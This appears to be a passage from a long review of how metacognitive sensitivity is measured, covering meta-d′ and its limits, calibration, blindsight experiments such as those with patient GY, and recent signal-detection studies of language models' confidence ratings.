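Maniscalco and Lau illustrated the method by simulating ten million trials with d′ = 2 and a four-point rating scale, adding noise to the evidence after the choice and before the rating. The noise had the same standard deviation as the original evidence. The fit gave a meta-d′ of 1.07, a little over half of d′. They describe the measure as "descriptive but not explanatory" because different faults could produce the same value. For example, confidence criteria that vary from trial to trial also lower meta-d′.

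The same model can be used to score A, B and C if their questions had two options, each equally often right, and they favoured neither. Getting 75% right then means a d′ of 1.35. Meta-d′ is 1.93 for A, 2.18 for B and 0 for C, and dividing by d′ gives ratios of 1.43, 1.61 and 0. A's and B's confidence ratings therefore separate right from wrong answers better than an ideal observer's would at the same accuracy. A is highly confident in 40% of its wrong answers and 80% of its right ones, while an ideal observer with the same accuracy and the same 40% rate for wrong answers would be highly confident in about 70% of its right ones.

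### Mixed difficulty and other limits of the ratio

A subject can beat the ideal observer when questions differ in difficulty, because the ideal observer model assumes they are equally difficult. A hypothetical fourth subject, D, also gets 600 of 800 right, answering 380 of 400 easy questions and 220 of 400 hard ones correctly. D is highly confident about every easy question and none of the hard ones. This gives a type 2 hit rate of 0.63, a false alarm rate of 0.10 and a one-point area of 0.77, which is better than A or B. But D's ratings don't vary within either group, so someone who knew which questions were easy could have filled them in without seeing D's answers.

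The problem is common in human experiments. Many use a staircase, a procedure that adjusts the task's difficulty as the subject goes along, and Katyal and Fleming warn that this variation can artificially raise the ratio. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, call the effect metacognitive inflation. Rahnev advises using a single level of difficulty. This is feasible with flickering dots but much less so with questions about history or law. On those questions, a model that doubts an answer only because the topic is usually hard would get an inflated ratio, as D does.

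The ratio also doesn't fully remove the effect of task performance. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, tested it in simulations and in the Confidence Database, a shared collection of human experiments. In the simulations, the ratio fell towards zero as performance approached chance, unless the noise in the ratings was either very small or total. In the human data, it declined slightly as d′ rose, with a regression coefficient of −0.08. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ did worse, at −0.17. Rahnev found a similar result in 2025: going from hard to easy trials changed the ratio by a Cohen's d of only −0.18, compared with 2.47 for meta-d′. The ratio therefore removes most of the effect of performance, and Rahnev still recommends it as a default, preferably alongside other measures.

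The ratio becomes unstable when d′ is small because it divides by a number close to zero. Among people with at least 400 trials and a d′ above 0.5, Guggenmos found that 2.4% had negative ratios and 4% had ratios above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, those figures were 4% and 10%. Rahnev suggests aiming for a d′ above 1, or about 69% correct, and at least 100 trials. When data are scarce, as in studies of patients, the method in Fleming's *HMeta-d* (2017) estimates a whole group together, so that noisy individual results count for less.

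The Gaussian assumption causes a separate problem. Maniscalco and Lau simulated subjects whose two evidence distributions had different spreads. A model with equal spreads fitted the data well, but only when it included greater insight into one kind of answer than the other. A model with unequal spreads likewise fitted data from subjects whose spreads were equal but whose insight differed between the two kinds of answer, so we can't tell from the ratings which description is right.

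Finally, the method needs a choice between two options. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no fixed list of options, so they have no d′. A researcher can still calculate the area under the type 2 ROC for those questions, but that area depends on how well the model performs.

### Calibration and sensitivity

Only ratings given as probabilities can be well or badly calibrated, since a 4 on a four-point scale doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. Good calibration doesn't require sensitivity. If C had said 75% after every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but its ratings wouldn't have distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

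The Brier score combines sensitivity and bias. It is the average of (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Fleming and Lau break it down into O + C − R. O is p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of right answers. C, the calibration error, is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the proportion of right answers among those given that probability. R, the resolution, is the variance of those proportions across the stated probabilities.

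Fleming and Lau give the example of a subject who is right 60% of the time, and who reports 90% confidence for every right answer and 80% for every wrong one. The outcome variance (O) is 0.24, the calibration error (C) is 0.262 and the resolution (R) is 0.24, so the Brier score, O + C − R, is 0.262. Fleming and Lau think that more widely spaced ratings would improve the subject's resolution, but by their formula it is already at its maximum, because the two ratings perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. A second subject with the same accuracy who reports 60% every time has no calibration error and no resolution, and gets a better (lower) score of 0.24, even though these ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all.

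Anyone with a record of the first subject's answers could correct its calibration by reading 90% as 100% and 80% as 0%, but no relabelling can improve the second subject's ratings. Sensitivity is therefore the more useful property for judging whether a subject has any information about its own correctness.

### Why ideal ratings need no second-order processing

A subject can have a ratio of 1 without observing their own decisions, as Fleming and Daw (2017) show in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*. Suppose dots on a screen move left or right, and on each trial the subject receives a number x, drawn from a bell curve with variance σ², centred on −1 for left and 1 for right. The subject answers "right" if x is above zero. If both directions are equally likely, Bayes' rule makes the probability that the answer is correct 1/(1 + exp(−2|x|/σ²)). With σ = 1, an x of 0.05 gives a confidence of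 52%, and an x of 1.5 gives 95%.

These ratings are as good as the evidence allows, so meta-d′ equals d′. But x is evidence about the dots, and the subject needs no representation of having made a decision or of how it went. Fleming and Daw call this a first-order model because one internal state drives both the choice and the confidence. A language model that picked the likelier of two tokens and stated that token's probability would do the same. "Type 2" refers to the task, which a subject can do perfectly with first-order processing alone.

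Fleming and Daw compare this with two other models. In the postdecisional model, more evidence about the dots arrives after the choice. In the second-order model, the evidence behind the confidence rating is separate from the evidence behind the choice, but correlated with it. The subject uses the confidence evidence and the choice itself to estimate how likely the choice was to be correct, much as they would judge somebody else's decision.

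Some findings that look like signs of self-monitoring fit all three models. For example, people's confidence typically rises with the strength of the stimulus when they are right and falls with it when they are wrong, and Fleming and Daw reproduced this pattern with every model. Error detection is more useful for telling the models apart. In the first-order model, the subject always chooses the side that x favours, so confidence never drops below 50%. The other two models allow it to drop lower, and both can also produce a meta-d′ above d′. A meta-d′/d′ ratio above 1 could therefore come from late evidence, second-order processing or, as with D, questions of mixed difficulty.

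Only the second-order model predicts that making the choice will affect confidence. Under that model, people's confidence should distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones better when they rate it after choosing than before, and it should be lower on average. Siedlecka and colleagues, cited by Fleming and Daw, tested this with anagrams. They found that confidence distinguished right from wrong answers better after the choice, but the drop in confidence was not statistically significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two more experiments. Efficiency rose in both when people had information about their own action, and confidence also fell in the second.

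The same test would be harder to interpret in a language model, because by the time the model rates its confidence, its answer is usually in the text, where any outsider can read it.

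## How blindsight researchers test a report of not seeing

Confidence ratings test whether people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their field of view and have nothing to base an answer on, but when an experimenter makes them guess what is there, they are right more often than chance. Psychologists have argued for over forty years about whether these reports of not seeing are accurate, and have devised several ways to test them.

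### Patients who guess correctly about what they deny seeing

Blindsight follows damage to the primary visual cortex (V1), the area at the back of the brain through which most visual information passes. Each half of the brain has a V1 that serves the opposite half of the visual field, so someone who loses the left one reports blindness to everything to the right of where they are looking. Smaller pathways from the eyes bypass V1, and Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022), in *The nature of blindsight*, consider them strong candidates for carrying the remaining vision.

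DB, the first blindsight patient whom researchers studied at length, reported seeing nothing to his left. Larry Weiskrantz and colleagues flashed lights there and asked him to guess where they were. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, his eye movements matched the positions weakly, but his pointing matched them very clearly. He could also tell an X from an O, though perhaps not by their shapes. Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, points out that DB fell to chance with figures whose lines had the same orientations. Much later, Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz, in *Can blindsight be superior to 'sighted-sight'?*, found that he reliably detected a small patch of stripes with only 7% contrast, but he seems to have recovered some genuine sight by then, which makes his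 later results harder to interpret.

Most of the tests below involve GY, who lost nearly all of his left V1 in a traffic accident at age eight. In one experiment, a black disc flashed during one of two short intervals, and GY had to say which. When the disc appeared at a single location he knew in advance, he was right 98% of the time but reported awareness on only 65% of trials.

Researchers distinguish two types of blindsight. In type 1, the patient reports no awareness of any kind. In type 2, the patient feels that something happened but denies that the experience was visual. The same patient can show both, depending on the stimulus. GY often has some awareness of moving targets, and compared one to "a mouse under a blanket".

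### Unconscious vision, or faint vision and a high criterion

The usual interpretation is that GY's brain processes the disc without him being aware of it. If so, people can deliberately use visual information they are not conscious of, which is why consciousness researchers give so much weight to a few patients.

Campion, Latto and Smith suggested in 1983 that blindsight patients may see something so faint and strange that they don't count it as seeing, and Phillips defends a version of this explanation. Suppose a viewer is shown a dim line and has to say whether there was a line, then guess whether it was horizontal or vertical. A cautious viewer says no whenever the evidence is weak, but weak evidence can still favour one direction over the other, so the guess may well be right. On this account, the patient GY has a single visual signal, which is conscious, and a high criterion for reporting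 it. The usual interpretation needs a second, unconscious signal, which Phillips counts against it.

Michel and Lau (2021), in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli. They base their case on faint targets that are static or move slowly, for which the patient GY usually reports no awareness. They also argue that a vague sense of something having happened can't explain how a patient correctly chooses between two features.

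Phillips has a partial answer to that. GY said that red gave him a stronger feeling than green, and with only two options, a difference in strength is enough to tell them apart. His colour judgements also depended on sudden changes. He told red from blue 92% of the time when the patch appeared in front of him, but only 48% of the time when he opened his eyes after it had appeared. Strength alone explains less clearly how he could tell which way a target was moving, although moving targets are also the ones he most readily reports noticing.

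### Comparing yes/no answers with forced choices

If GY merely has a high criterion for reporting that he saw something, a sensitivity measure that doesn't depend on the criterion should give the same result for yes/no and forced-choice questions. Researchers have to convert the scores to a common scale before comparing them, because a forced choice between two intervals is easier than a yes/no judgement about one.

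The viewer compares the evidence in the first interval, x₁, with the evidence in the second, x₂, and picks the interval with more. The answer therefore depends on the difference, x₁ − x₂, which averages d′ when the target came first and −d′ when it came second. Each interval adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2. The means of its two distributions are 2d′ apart, which is 2d′/√2, or √2 × d′, in standard deviations. Dividing forced-choice sensitivity by √2 puts it on the same scale as yes/no sensitivity.

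Percentages of correct answers can be misleading here. In a yes/no task with targets on half the trials, a viewer with a d′ of 1 and a criterion, c, of 2 says yes to only 7% of the targets and gets 53% of all trials right. The same viewer gets 76% right in the forced-choice task. An experimenter who looked only at the percentages would see near-blindness in one task and decent vision in the other, although the viewer has the same evidence in both.

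Azzopardi and Cowey (1997), in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?*, measured GY's sensitivity separately from his criterion in both tasks. Their results and those of a 1998 follow-up showed that the critics were partly right. GY's criterion was about 2 in the yes/no task and about 0 in the forced-choice task. It was also about 0 when he could answer "yes" or guess, rather than "yes" or "no". For moving targets, his sensitivity was the same in both tasks after conversion to a common scale, so a high criterion was enough to explain the difference in his answers.

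For static targets, GY's forced-choice sensitivity was higher than his yes/no sensitivity even after the conversion, which was not true of the control subjects. Michel and Lau add that the conversion also worked in GY's sighted field. The remaining difference counts against pure response bias, because a steady reluctance to say yes would have left the two sensitivities equal.

Phillips questions the √2 rule because one review of the experimental literature found little reason to accept it in general. But a general failure of the rule would not explain why it held for the controls and for moving targets, and failed only for GY with static targets.

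An unstable criterion is a better explanation, and Azzopardi and Cowey suggested it themselves in 2001. If the criterion varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of s, the measured yes/no sensitivity falls to d′/√(1 + s²). With s = 1, a true d′ of 2 would be measured as 1.41. The forced-choice task avoids this problem because the viewer only compares two intervals. GY's answers did depend on earlier trials in a way that fits a drifting criterion. The gap between the two tasks therefore rules out a fixed bias, but it could still come from a single conscious signal judged against a varying criterion.

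Researchers disagree about why GY's criterion would be unstable only for static targets. Michel and Lau suggest that he has nothing to anchor the criterion to because he doesn't consciously see those targets. Phillips thinks GY may lack the earlier experiences needed to keep it steady. Michel and Lau reply that this would explain the difference only if he had more such experience with motion, for which there is no evidence.

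### The same comparison in monkeys

Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, trained two macaques on a forced-choice task and a yes/no task, then surgically removed the left V1 of each. In the forced-choice task, a target appeared in one of two places and the monkey had to look at it. In the yes/no task, the same targets appeared on only some trials, and the monkey had to keep its eyes still when there was no target. The monkeys did both tasks in the same session, unlike in earlier work with monkeys.

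The researchers also tested very faint targets in the undamaged field, to see whether poor visibility alone could explain any difference. The last column below gives the yes/no rate they would expect from the forced-choice score after removing lucky guesses. For example, a score of 90% implies that the monkey located 80% of the targets and guessed half of the rest correctly.

| | Forced choice, correct | Yes/no, looked at the target | Yes/no rate expected |
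|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged field, monkey T | 93.8% | 50.6% | 87.6% |
| Damaged field, monkey A | 92.4% | 58.3% | 84.8% |
| Normal field, faint target, monkey T | 83.3% | 70.0% | 66.6% |
| Normal field, faint target, monkey A | 91.2% | 83.9% | 82.4% |

The expected rates are based on the assumption that a monkey either locates a target or has no information about it, whereas in signal detection theory the information is graded. Yoshida and Isa therefore also varied how often targets appeared, to make the monkeys more or less willing to look, and traced a full ROC curve over several thousand trials. In both monkeys, sensitivity in the damaged field was still higher for forced choice than for yes/no. For faint targets in the normal field, sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two tasks.

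In the damaged field, these monkeys were biased towards looking, their equivalent of saying yes. The bias was clear in monkey T and just short of significance in monkey A. A high criterion like GY's therefore can't explain their missed targets, though an unstable one still could. Whether the monkeys were aware of the targets is a separate question, since they were working for juice and made no report about what they saw. GY's reluctance to say yes also disappeared when he could guess instead of saying no, which is closer to the monkeys' situation.

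### Graded scales and patient SL

A patient answering a yes/no question has to report a faint, odd experience as either "seen" or "not seen". The perceptual awareness scale has four levels: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience and a clear one. An early study of a patient, GR, found that her blindsight disappeared when she used this scale, because she was accurate only when she reported some experience of the stimulus. But she did only 33 trials, spread over eleven locations and three durations.

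Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, ran a much larger study with SL, a 45-year-old woman who had lost all of her left V1 to a stroke. In the first experiment, she chose between two options for one feature of a stimulus, then said whether she had seen the feature or guessed. In the second, she used the awareness scale instead. She did 320 trials per feature with these stimuli in each experiment.

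| Feature | Correct when "guessed" | Correct with "no experience" | Correct with "brief glimpse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 56.9% | 55.1% | 53.3% |
| Colour | 60.4% | 50.2% | 51.2% |
| Contrast | 61.0% | too few trials | 65.5% |
| Apparent motion | 53.3% | 52.8% | 48.4% |
| Real motion | 55.3% | 47.4% | 50.6% |

In the first experiment, SL guessed significantly above chance for everything except apparent motion, as expected in type 1 blindsight. When she rated her awareness on a scale, she was above chance only for contrast, scoring 65.5% when she reported a brief glimpse and 76.8% when she reported an almost clear experience. Mazzi and colleagues conclude that her remaining ability depended on conscious vision.

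The scale changed SL's reports. She acknowledged awareness on about 11% of trials in the first experiment and 65% in the second. The conclusion about accuracy is less certain. For the contrast stimuli, she reported no experience on about three trials (under 1%), too few to show how well she would have done without any awareness. For the colour stimuli, her overall accuracy fell from about 60% to 51%. A new scale can move trials from one rating to another, but that can't lower overall accuracy. Something else must have changed between the experiments, perhaps because the second one mixed in stimuli that were almost impossible to tell apart.

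SL's glimpses did carry information about whether a stimulus was there. When the screen was empty, she reported no experience on 94% to 99% of trials for orientation, colour and real motion. Yet the glimpses didn't help her choose between red and green. Michel and Lau use this against Phillips, since being aware that something appeared is not the same as being aware of the feature being tested. Derrien and colleagues describe a sharper version, which they call blindsense, though the idea remains controversial. When the scale offered "I felt something" as an answer, about half of the patients in one group could report sensing a stimulus but were at chance in forced-choice tasks.

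The wording of a question can affect what people report, much as the scale can. Stoerig and Barth flashed bright targets across GY's blind field and told him to press a button when he saw something. He hardly pressed it. When they changed the instruction to "aware of something", he responded across substantial parts of the same field. Phillips interprets this as a shift in criterion. Michel and Lau think GY may have learned to recognise side effects of a stimulus, such as his own eye movements, and could use them to infer that something had appeared without seeing what it was.

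### Betting on the answer

Wagering avoids words like "see" and "aware". After each decision, the patient bets a larger or smaller amount of money on being right. Researchers reason that anyone who is aware of the information behind a decision will use it to win money.

In 2007, Persaud, McLeod and Cowey had GY bet on his decisions about whether a target was present. Phillips reports that 70% of GY's decisions were correct, but he bet optimally only 48% of the time. Persaud and colleagues treated wagering as an objective measure of awareness, and by that measure GY had very little awareness.

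Loss aversion could produce the same result. Someone who dislikes losing a pound twice as much as they like winning one will prefer the larger bet only when they are more than two-thirds sure of being right. If a faint but conscious impression makes them 60% sure, they will bet low, even though a higher bet would earn more on average. Their caution about money would look like ignorance of the stimulus. In the terms used for confidence ratings, the measure mixes type 2 sensitivity with type 2 bias.

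Another flaw in the game is that a player who is right 70% of the time makes the most money by always betting high, even without knowing which particular answers are right. So optimal betting would not have been evidence of awareness either.

### Doing the opposite of what the stimulus indicates

In an exclusion task, the patient has to avoid the answer that the stimulus suggests. Persaud and Cowey showed GY a patch of stripes in either the upper or lower part of his visual field and asked him to name the place where it had *not* appeared. As the contrast increased, he got better at this in his sighted field but worse in his blind field. At high contrast in his blind field, he chose the patch's actual location 62% of the time, almost as often as when asked to choose it (64%).

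According to Phillips, GY named the target's location, which was the wrong answer on this task, 62% of the time. Derrien and colleagues describe him as performing at chance, but someone with no information would name that location only half the time. GY evidently had the information, and it biased him towards the wrong answer. Persaud and Cowey argued that he would have used it correctly if it had been conscious.

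Phillips suggests how a person with faint conscious vision could make the same errors. GY might choose whichever place gives the stronger impression, as before, and switch to the other place only when he is confident that he saw the target. With a criterion as high as his, he would rarely switch. The task therefore still depends on a criterion, even though it needs no verbal report. Those who think GY's vision was unconscious must also explain why, if unconscious information could guide his slow, voluntary choices, he couldn't simply reverse the answer.

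The exclusion task establishes that GY had information about the target that he failed to use as instructed. His errors would look the same whether he was unaware of this information or didn't trust it.

### Matching performance in the blind and sighted fields

Patients usually do better in their sighted field, so more frequent reports of awareness there could just reflect better vision. Persaud and colleagues controlled for this in 2011 by showing the patient GY weaker stimuli in his sighted field until he could tell them apart equally well in both fields. He still reported awareness on 43% of trials in the sighted field and 3% in the blind field.

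They also had him bet on his answers, and he bet high equally often in both fields. Michel and Lau argue that this rules out loss aversion, tiredness and general caution, because any of these that lowered his reports in the blind field should have lowered his bets there too. However, his high bets were less closely related to his accuracy in the blind field. He seems to have known that he was doing well overall but been less able to tell which answers were right. His accuracy and his rate of high bets were the same in both fields, so neither can explain this difference, which makes it stronger evidence than the 2007 wagers.

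Phillips objects that equal performance doesn't imply equal experience. A colour-blind person can tell whether a traffic light means stop from its position, and someone who can't perceive shapes can tell from its colour. Both answer correctly, but their experiences differ. GY might likewise have one criterion for reporting the ordinary visual experiences in his sighted field and a much higher one for reporting the strange ones in his blind field.

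The same thing can happen in people with undamaged vision. Lau and Passingham briefly showed people a shape, followed by a second shape that masked it. People identified the first shape equally well at delays of 33 and 104 milliseconds, but at 33 milliseconds they were less willing to say they had seen it. Another team pointed out that the shapes fuse into one at the shorter delay, so people can work out what the first shape was without feeling they saw it separately.

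Michel and Lau find this unconvincing for GY, because his reports also vary within the blind field. Moving an identical stimulus to another location there can change how often he reports awareness without a corresponding change in performance. They see no independent reason to think the experience in one location is less "visual" than in the other. *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* raises the more basic worry that matching performance makes sense only if awareness and performance can vary independently. If they can't, holding performance constant while varying awareness is like comparing people of different heights while controlling for the length of their bones. GY's case can't easily settle this, since whether the two vary independently in him is the point in dispute.

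### Similar results in people with undamaged vision

Earlier studies had found that healthy people could still respond to things they said they hadn't seen when a magnetic pulse disrupted their visual cortex. In *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight*, Lloyd, Abrahamyan and Harris (2013) tested whether this temporary blindsight was real. They showed people a tilted bar or nothing, and 100 milliseconds later applied the pulse to the back of the head or, as a control, to the top. People said whether they had seen a bar and then guessed which way it leaned.

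The pulse to the back of the head impaired vision, roughly halving d′ in the first experiment, from 1.47 to 0.71. In the second experiment, ten students guessed the bar's orientation and said whether they had seen it. Ordinary caution about saying yes produced a pattern that looks like blindsight. On trials where the students said no, they guessed right 63% of the time after a pulse to the back of the head, and 75% of the time after a pulse to the top of the head, which left the visual cortex undisturbed. Yes/no sensitivity was at least as high as forced-choice sensitivity.

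The comparison is looser than the one with GY, because detecting a bar and judging its tilt may depend on different information. The study shows that researchers can easily get correct guesses about "unseen" stimuli from healthy people. It doesn't explain the gap that Azzopardi and Cowey found, because these volunteers showed no such gap.

Caution also affects people who miss things because their attention is elsewhere. In experiments on inattentional blindness, people concentrating on a task often fail to report an unexpected object, most famously a person in a gorilla suit. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) repeated such experiments with about 25,000 people. Each person was shown at most one unexpected object, because a second would no longer be unexpected, so the researchers pooled everyone's answers and analysed them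 as if they came from a single subject.

In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer while a red line appeared to one side. Just under 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual, but 63.6% of that group were right when they had to say which side the line had been on. A later experiment also asked people how confident they were, and the 204 who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing still did better than chance as a group (d′ = 0.34).

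Nartker and colleagues also showed some people no object and asked them the same question, which earlier studies had generally not done. In the largest of these experiments, 7% of those people said they had noticed something, compared with 71% of those who had been shown an object. Calculating d′ and c requires both percentages. Here d′ was 2.01 and c was 0.45, and the positive c means people leaned towards saying no.

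The sensitivity left among those who said no was usually small, and it varied by feature. In that largest experiment it was 0.12 for colour, 0.23 for shape, and indistinguishable from zero for location. The pooled results show that a group can have information even when everyone in it says no, but not whether everyone had a little or a few people had a lot.

### Ko and Lau's explanation: a criterion that was never reset

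Ko and Lau proposed in 2012 that blindsight is a failure to set the criterion properly. Setting it well requires some knowledge of how strong one's sensory signals usually are with and without a stimulus. After V1 damage the signals become much weaker, but the patient keeps using the old criterion.

As an invented example, suppose that before the damage, targets produce evidence averaging 4 standard deviations above the noise, and the criterion is halfway, at 2. The damage reduces the average for targets to 1. If the criterion stays at 2, the patient says yes to only 16% of targets. Lowering it to 0.5, the new halfway point, would raise that to 69%. In a forced-choice task, where the old criterion doesn't matter, the patient would be right 76% of the time.

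This would explain GY's high criterion. If the patient's picture of their own signals is also unstable, the criterion will vary, which would account for the gap with static targets. Someone who doesn't know what strong and weak signals look like will also have trouble, as GY did, betting on the right answers. Ko and Lau therefore regard blindsight as partly a second-order problem, in which the brain misjudges its own visual signals.

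The monkeys fit the account less well because they leaned towards answering "yes". Yoshida and Isa attribute this to the rewards and to the task, in which the monkeys answered "yes" by moving their eyes and "no" by holding still. *Deflating inflation* makes a different criticism, that Ko and Lau set out to explain patterns in patients' criteria and confidence ratings but assume without argument that these reveal what the patients' visual experience is like.

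### Whether a criterion can be part of seeing

Michel and Lau make a similar assumption, but they argue for it. They distinguish a response criterion, which determines when a person reports seeing something, from a perceptual criterion, which determines when sensory activity becomes an experience. Neurons that respond to elephants occasionally fire when no elephant is present, yet people don't have faint experiences of elephants when this happens. There may therefore be a level of activity below which a person experiences nothing, whatever they report.

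They cite a study that used light to alter the activity of V1 neurons in mice. This shifted the animals' criterion while barely changing their sensitivity. The shift happened unpredictably from one presentation to the next, probably too fast for the mice to have changed their strategy. So a high c doesn't necessarily mean a subject is holding back. GY might say no because the signal falls below his perceptual criterion, in which case he is unaware of it and his denial is true.

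Phillips replies that a second criterion complicates the theory, and that GY's reports shift with instructions, which should affect his answers more than his vision. But the two kinds of criterion can produce the same hits and false alarms. In *Better methods won't achieve consensus*, Phillips accepts that improved measures won't end the disagreement unless researchers agree on how bias and sensitivity relate to consciousness. In *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception*, Michel argues that many current procedures are too likely to miss unconscious perception, so a neutral method is hard to find.

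Both sides agree that GY has visual information that his yes/no answers leave out, and that he reveals more of it when he has to choose between alternatives. The tests are good at finding such information and at measuring how much of the denial comes from the subject's criterion for saying yes, and neither use requires the subject to be a person. They can't establish whether GY experiences anything when he says he doesn't.

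## Language models' confidence ratings analysed by signal detection

Confidence ratings are easy to collect from a language model. Researchers ask a question, ask how sure the model is, mark the answer, and repeat this thousands of times. The best-known early study is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022). Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, credits it with establishing that models can distinguish questions they answer correctly from questions they get wrong. Several papers from 2026 use signal detection theory to measure how well models do this, and how much of a good score comes from bias or from skill at the task.

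### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking it for a number, which is a self-report, or by using the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer, which involves no report. The usual score for the second method is the average log-probability, (1/L) Σ log pᵢ, where L is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of each. An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores −0.51, the same as two tokens at 0.6 each. If this score is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the model has some information about its own correctness, but its stated confidence might not use that information.

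*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected stated confidence from 33 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 school and professional subjects. Each model gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, without being prompted to reason first. The AUROC ranged from 0.498, about chance, for Google's very small Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For most of the larger models, stated confidence carried some information about whether the answer was right.

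These numbers are easy to get wrong. The first version of the atlas gave OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B an AUROC of 0.530, because the program that read the replies filled in a confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find a number, which happened on 980 of the 1,500 questions. After Cacioli removed these, the model's AUROC on the remaining 518 replies was 0.800.

Twenty of the models had also taken a different test, in which they chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. Their AUROC on that test did not predict their AUROC in the atlas (the rank correlation was 0.00). DeepSeek-R1, for example, withdrew 95% of its right answers on that test but had an AUROC of 0.769 in the atlas. The tests differed in both their questions and their way of answering, so either difference could explain the result. Whatever the cause, a single AUROC doesn't show how well a model judges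 itself in general.

Token probabilities may be a better guide than stated confidence. Cacioli cites a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues in which token probabilities better separated right answers from wrong ones. But token probabilities also depend on wording. Cacioli compared the probabilities that three small models gave to correct reference answers with those they gave to their own wrong answers. In most conditions the two were barely distinguishable. When Cacioli replaced the models' own wrong answers with randomly chosen wrong answers, sensitivity rose to between 1.7 and 3.4 on a version of d′ that allows for unequal spreads. A model's own mistake is text it was likely to write, but the model may assign a low probability to a correct answer in someone else's phrasing.

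### Removing the effect of task performance

In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) also calculated meta-d′ for two-option tasks, because AUROC rises with task performance. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in the same reply. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

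| Task | Model | d′ | AUROC | Meta-d′/d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

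GPT-5's AUROC is much higher in the first task than in the second, but its ratio hardly changes. The difference in AUROC therefore comes from the second task being harder, not from GPT-5 judging its answers less accurately. Across all nine rows, AUROC and d′ have a rank correlation of 0.9.

One model can score higher than another on AUROC but lower on the ratio. DeepSeek on the first task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Within a single task, the models ranked in much the same order on both measures. Their d′ values were similar in the first two tasks. In the third, GPT-5 had a much higher d′ but also the highest ratio.

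Every ratio is below 1, so by this measure all three models' ratings reflect only some of the evidence behind their answers. They may reflect even less than the ratios suggest, because some sentences are harder to classify than others, and mixed difficulty can inflate the ratio. Servajean and Servajean do not claim that the models monitor themselves.

### An information measure for open questions

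Most factual questions don't involve a two-option decision from which to calculate d′. Some researchers instead treat "right" and "wrong" as the two stimuli and confidence as the evidence. But d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 however well the model's confidence tracks its correctness. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, first used this method, then withdrew the results and switched to an information measure based on work by Peter Dayan.

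The measure, a normalised form of meta-I, is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

meta-I = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. If a proportion p of the answers are right, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The hypothetical subject A from the earlier comparison got 75% of its questions right, so H is 0.81. A was highly confident in 70% of its answers and got about 86% of those right, which leaves 0.59 bits of uncertainty. It got about half of the rest right, which leaves 1 bit. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.71, so A's ratings remove 0.10 of the 0.81 bits, or 12%. B's ratings remove 15%, and C's remove none.

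Cacioli applied signal detection analysis to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 5,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from a similar set, Natural Questions, at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer and sorted it into eight groups that each held an equal share of the model's answers at a temperature of 1. Defining the groups this way removes bias from a model's probabilities being high or low overall.

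The scores changed a good deal when Cacioli corrected the marking of the answers.

| Model (TriviaQA) | Accuracy, old marking | Accuracy, corrected | Meta-I, old marking | Meta-I, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

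The old marking program often rejected correct answers that appeared in a longer sentence, so it penalised wordy models. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Under that marking, the least accurate model seemed to have the most informative confidence, and the most accurate model the least. After the correction, Mistral fell from first place to third. The correlation between accuracy and meta-I went from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was zero on Natural Questions. Some marking errors remain, so the order could change again.

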